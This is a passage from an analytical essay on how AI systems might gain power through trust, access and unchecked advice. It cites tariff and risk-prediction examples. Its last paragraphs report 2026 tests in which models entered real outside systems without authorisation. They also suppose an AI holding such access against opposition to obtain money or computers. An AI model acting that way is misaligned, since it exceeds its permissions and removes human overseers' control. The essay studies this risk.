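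At first, the adviser has almost no power, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The mayor can read its plan for a new water system and ignore it. But if the adviser turns out to be right about ten difficult decisions in a row, the mayor may stop checking its advice. Patel counts trust among the main sources of power, and this adviser has earned it through capability. Barak and Edelman describe an AI adviser as one that explains its suggestions in terms people can check. Once nobody checks them, the adviser is in effect what they call an AI chief executive, which people have to follow blindly.

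A chatbot with no official authority may already have influenced world trade. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that AI had plausibly helped to determine American tariffs on other countries. According to the AI Futures Project, four of the most popular AI models recommended the same method when asked how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI. Even if a chatbot did influence the tariffs, that influence wasn't much power, because the chatbot couldn't have chosen a different trade policy and made officials adopt it. To do that reliably, it would have to be very persuasive, and researchers haven't yet compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders.

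Real examples of the mediocre system are easier to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier research covered about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Such a program may be just a formula with a few inputs, but it can affect whether someone goes to prison, because courts have chosen to use it. A widely used sepsis prediction tool missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, although it had seemed accurate in its developer's own tests.

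These examples support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a system's power depends heavily on its access. They also give some reason to doubt that people will limit that access sensibly, since institutions gave these programs important roles despite their weaknesses. More capable systems will probably get more access, because they can do more with it.

Capable AI systems may also be able to take access that nobody gave them. During tests in 2026, models from several developers entered real outside systems without authorisation. This shows that a lack of permission doesn't always stop a capable system, which supports part of the second premise and makes it harder to believe that control will be easy. It doesn't show that the models wanted power, that they could have kept their access once people tried to remove them, or that they could have turned it into lasting resources or influence. An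 AI that kept such access for months against determined opposition, and used it to obtain money or more computers, would be much stronger evidence that capability can bring power without permission.
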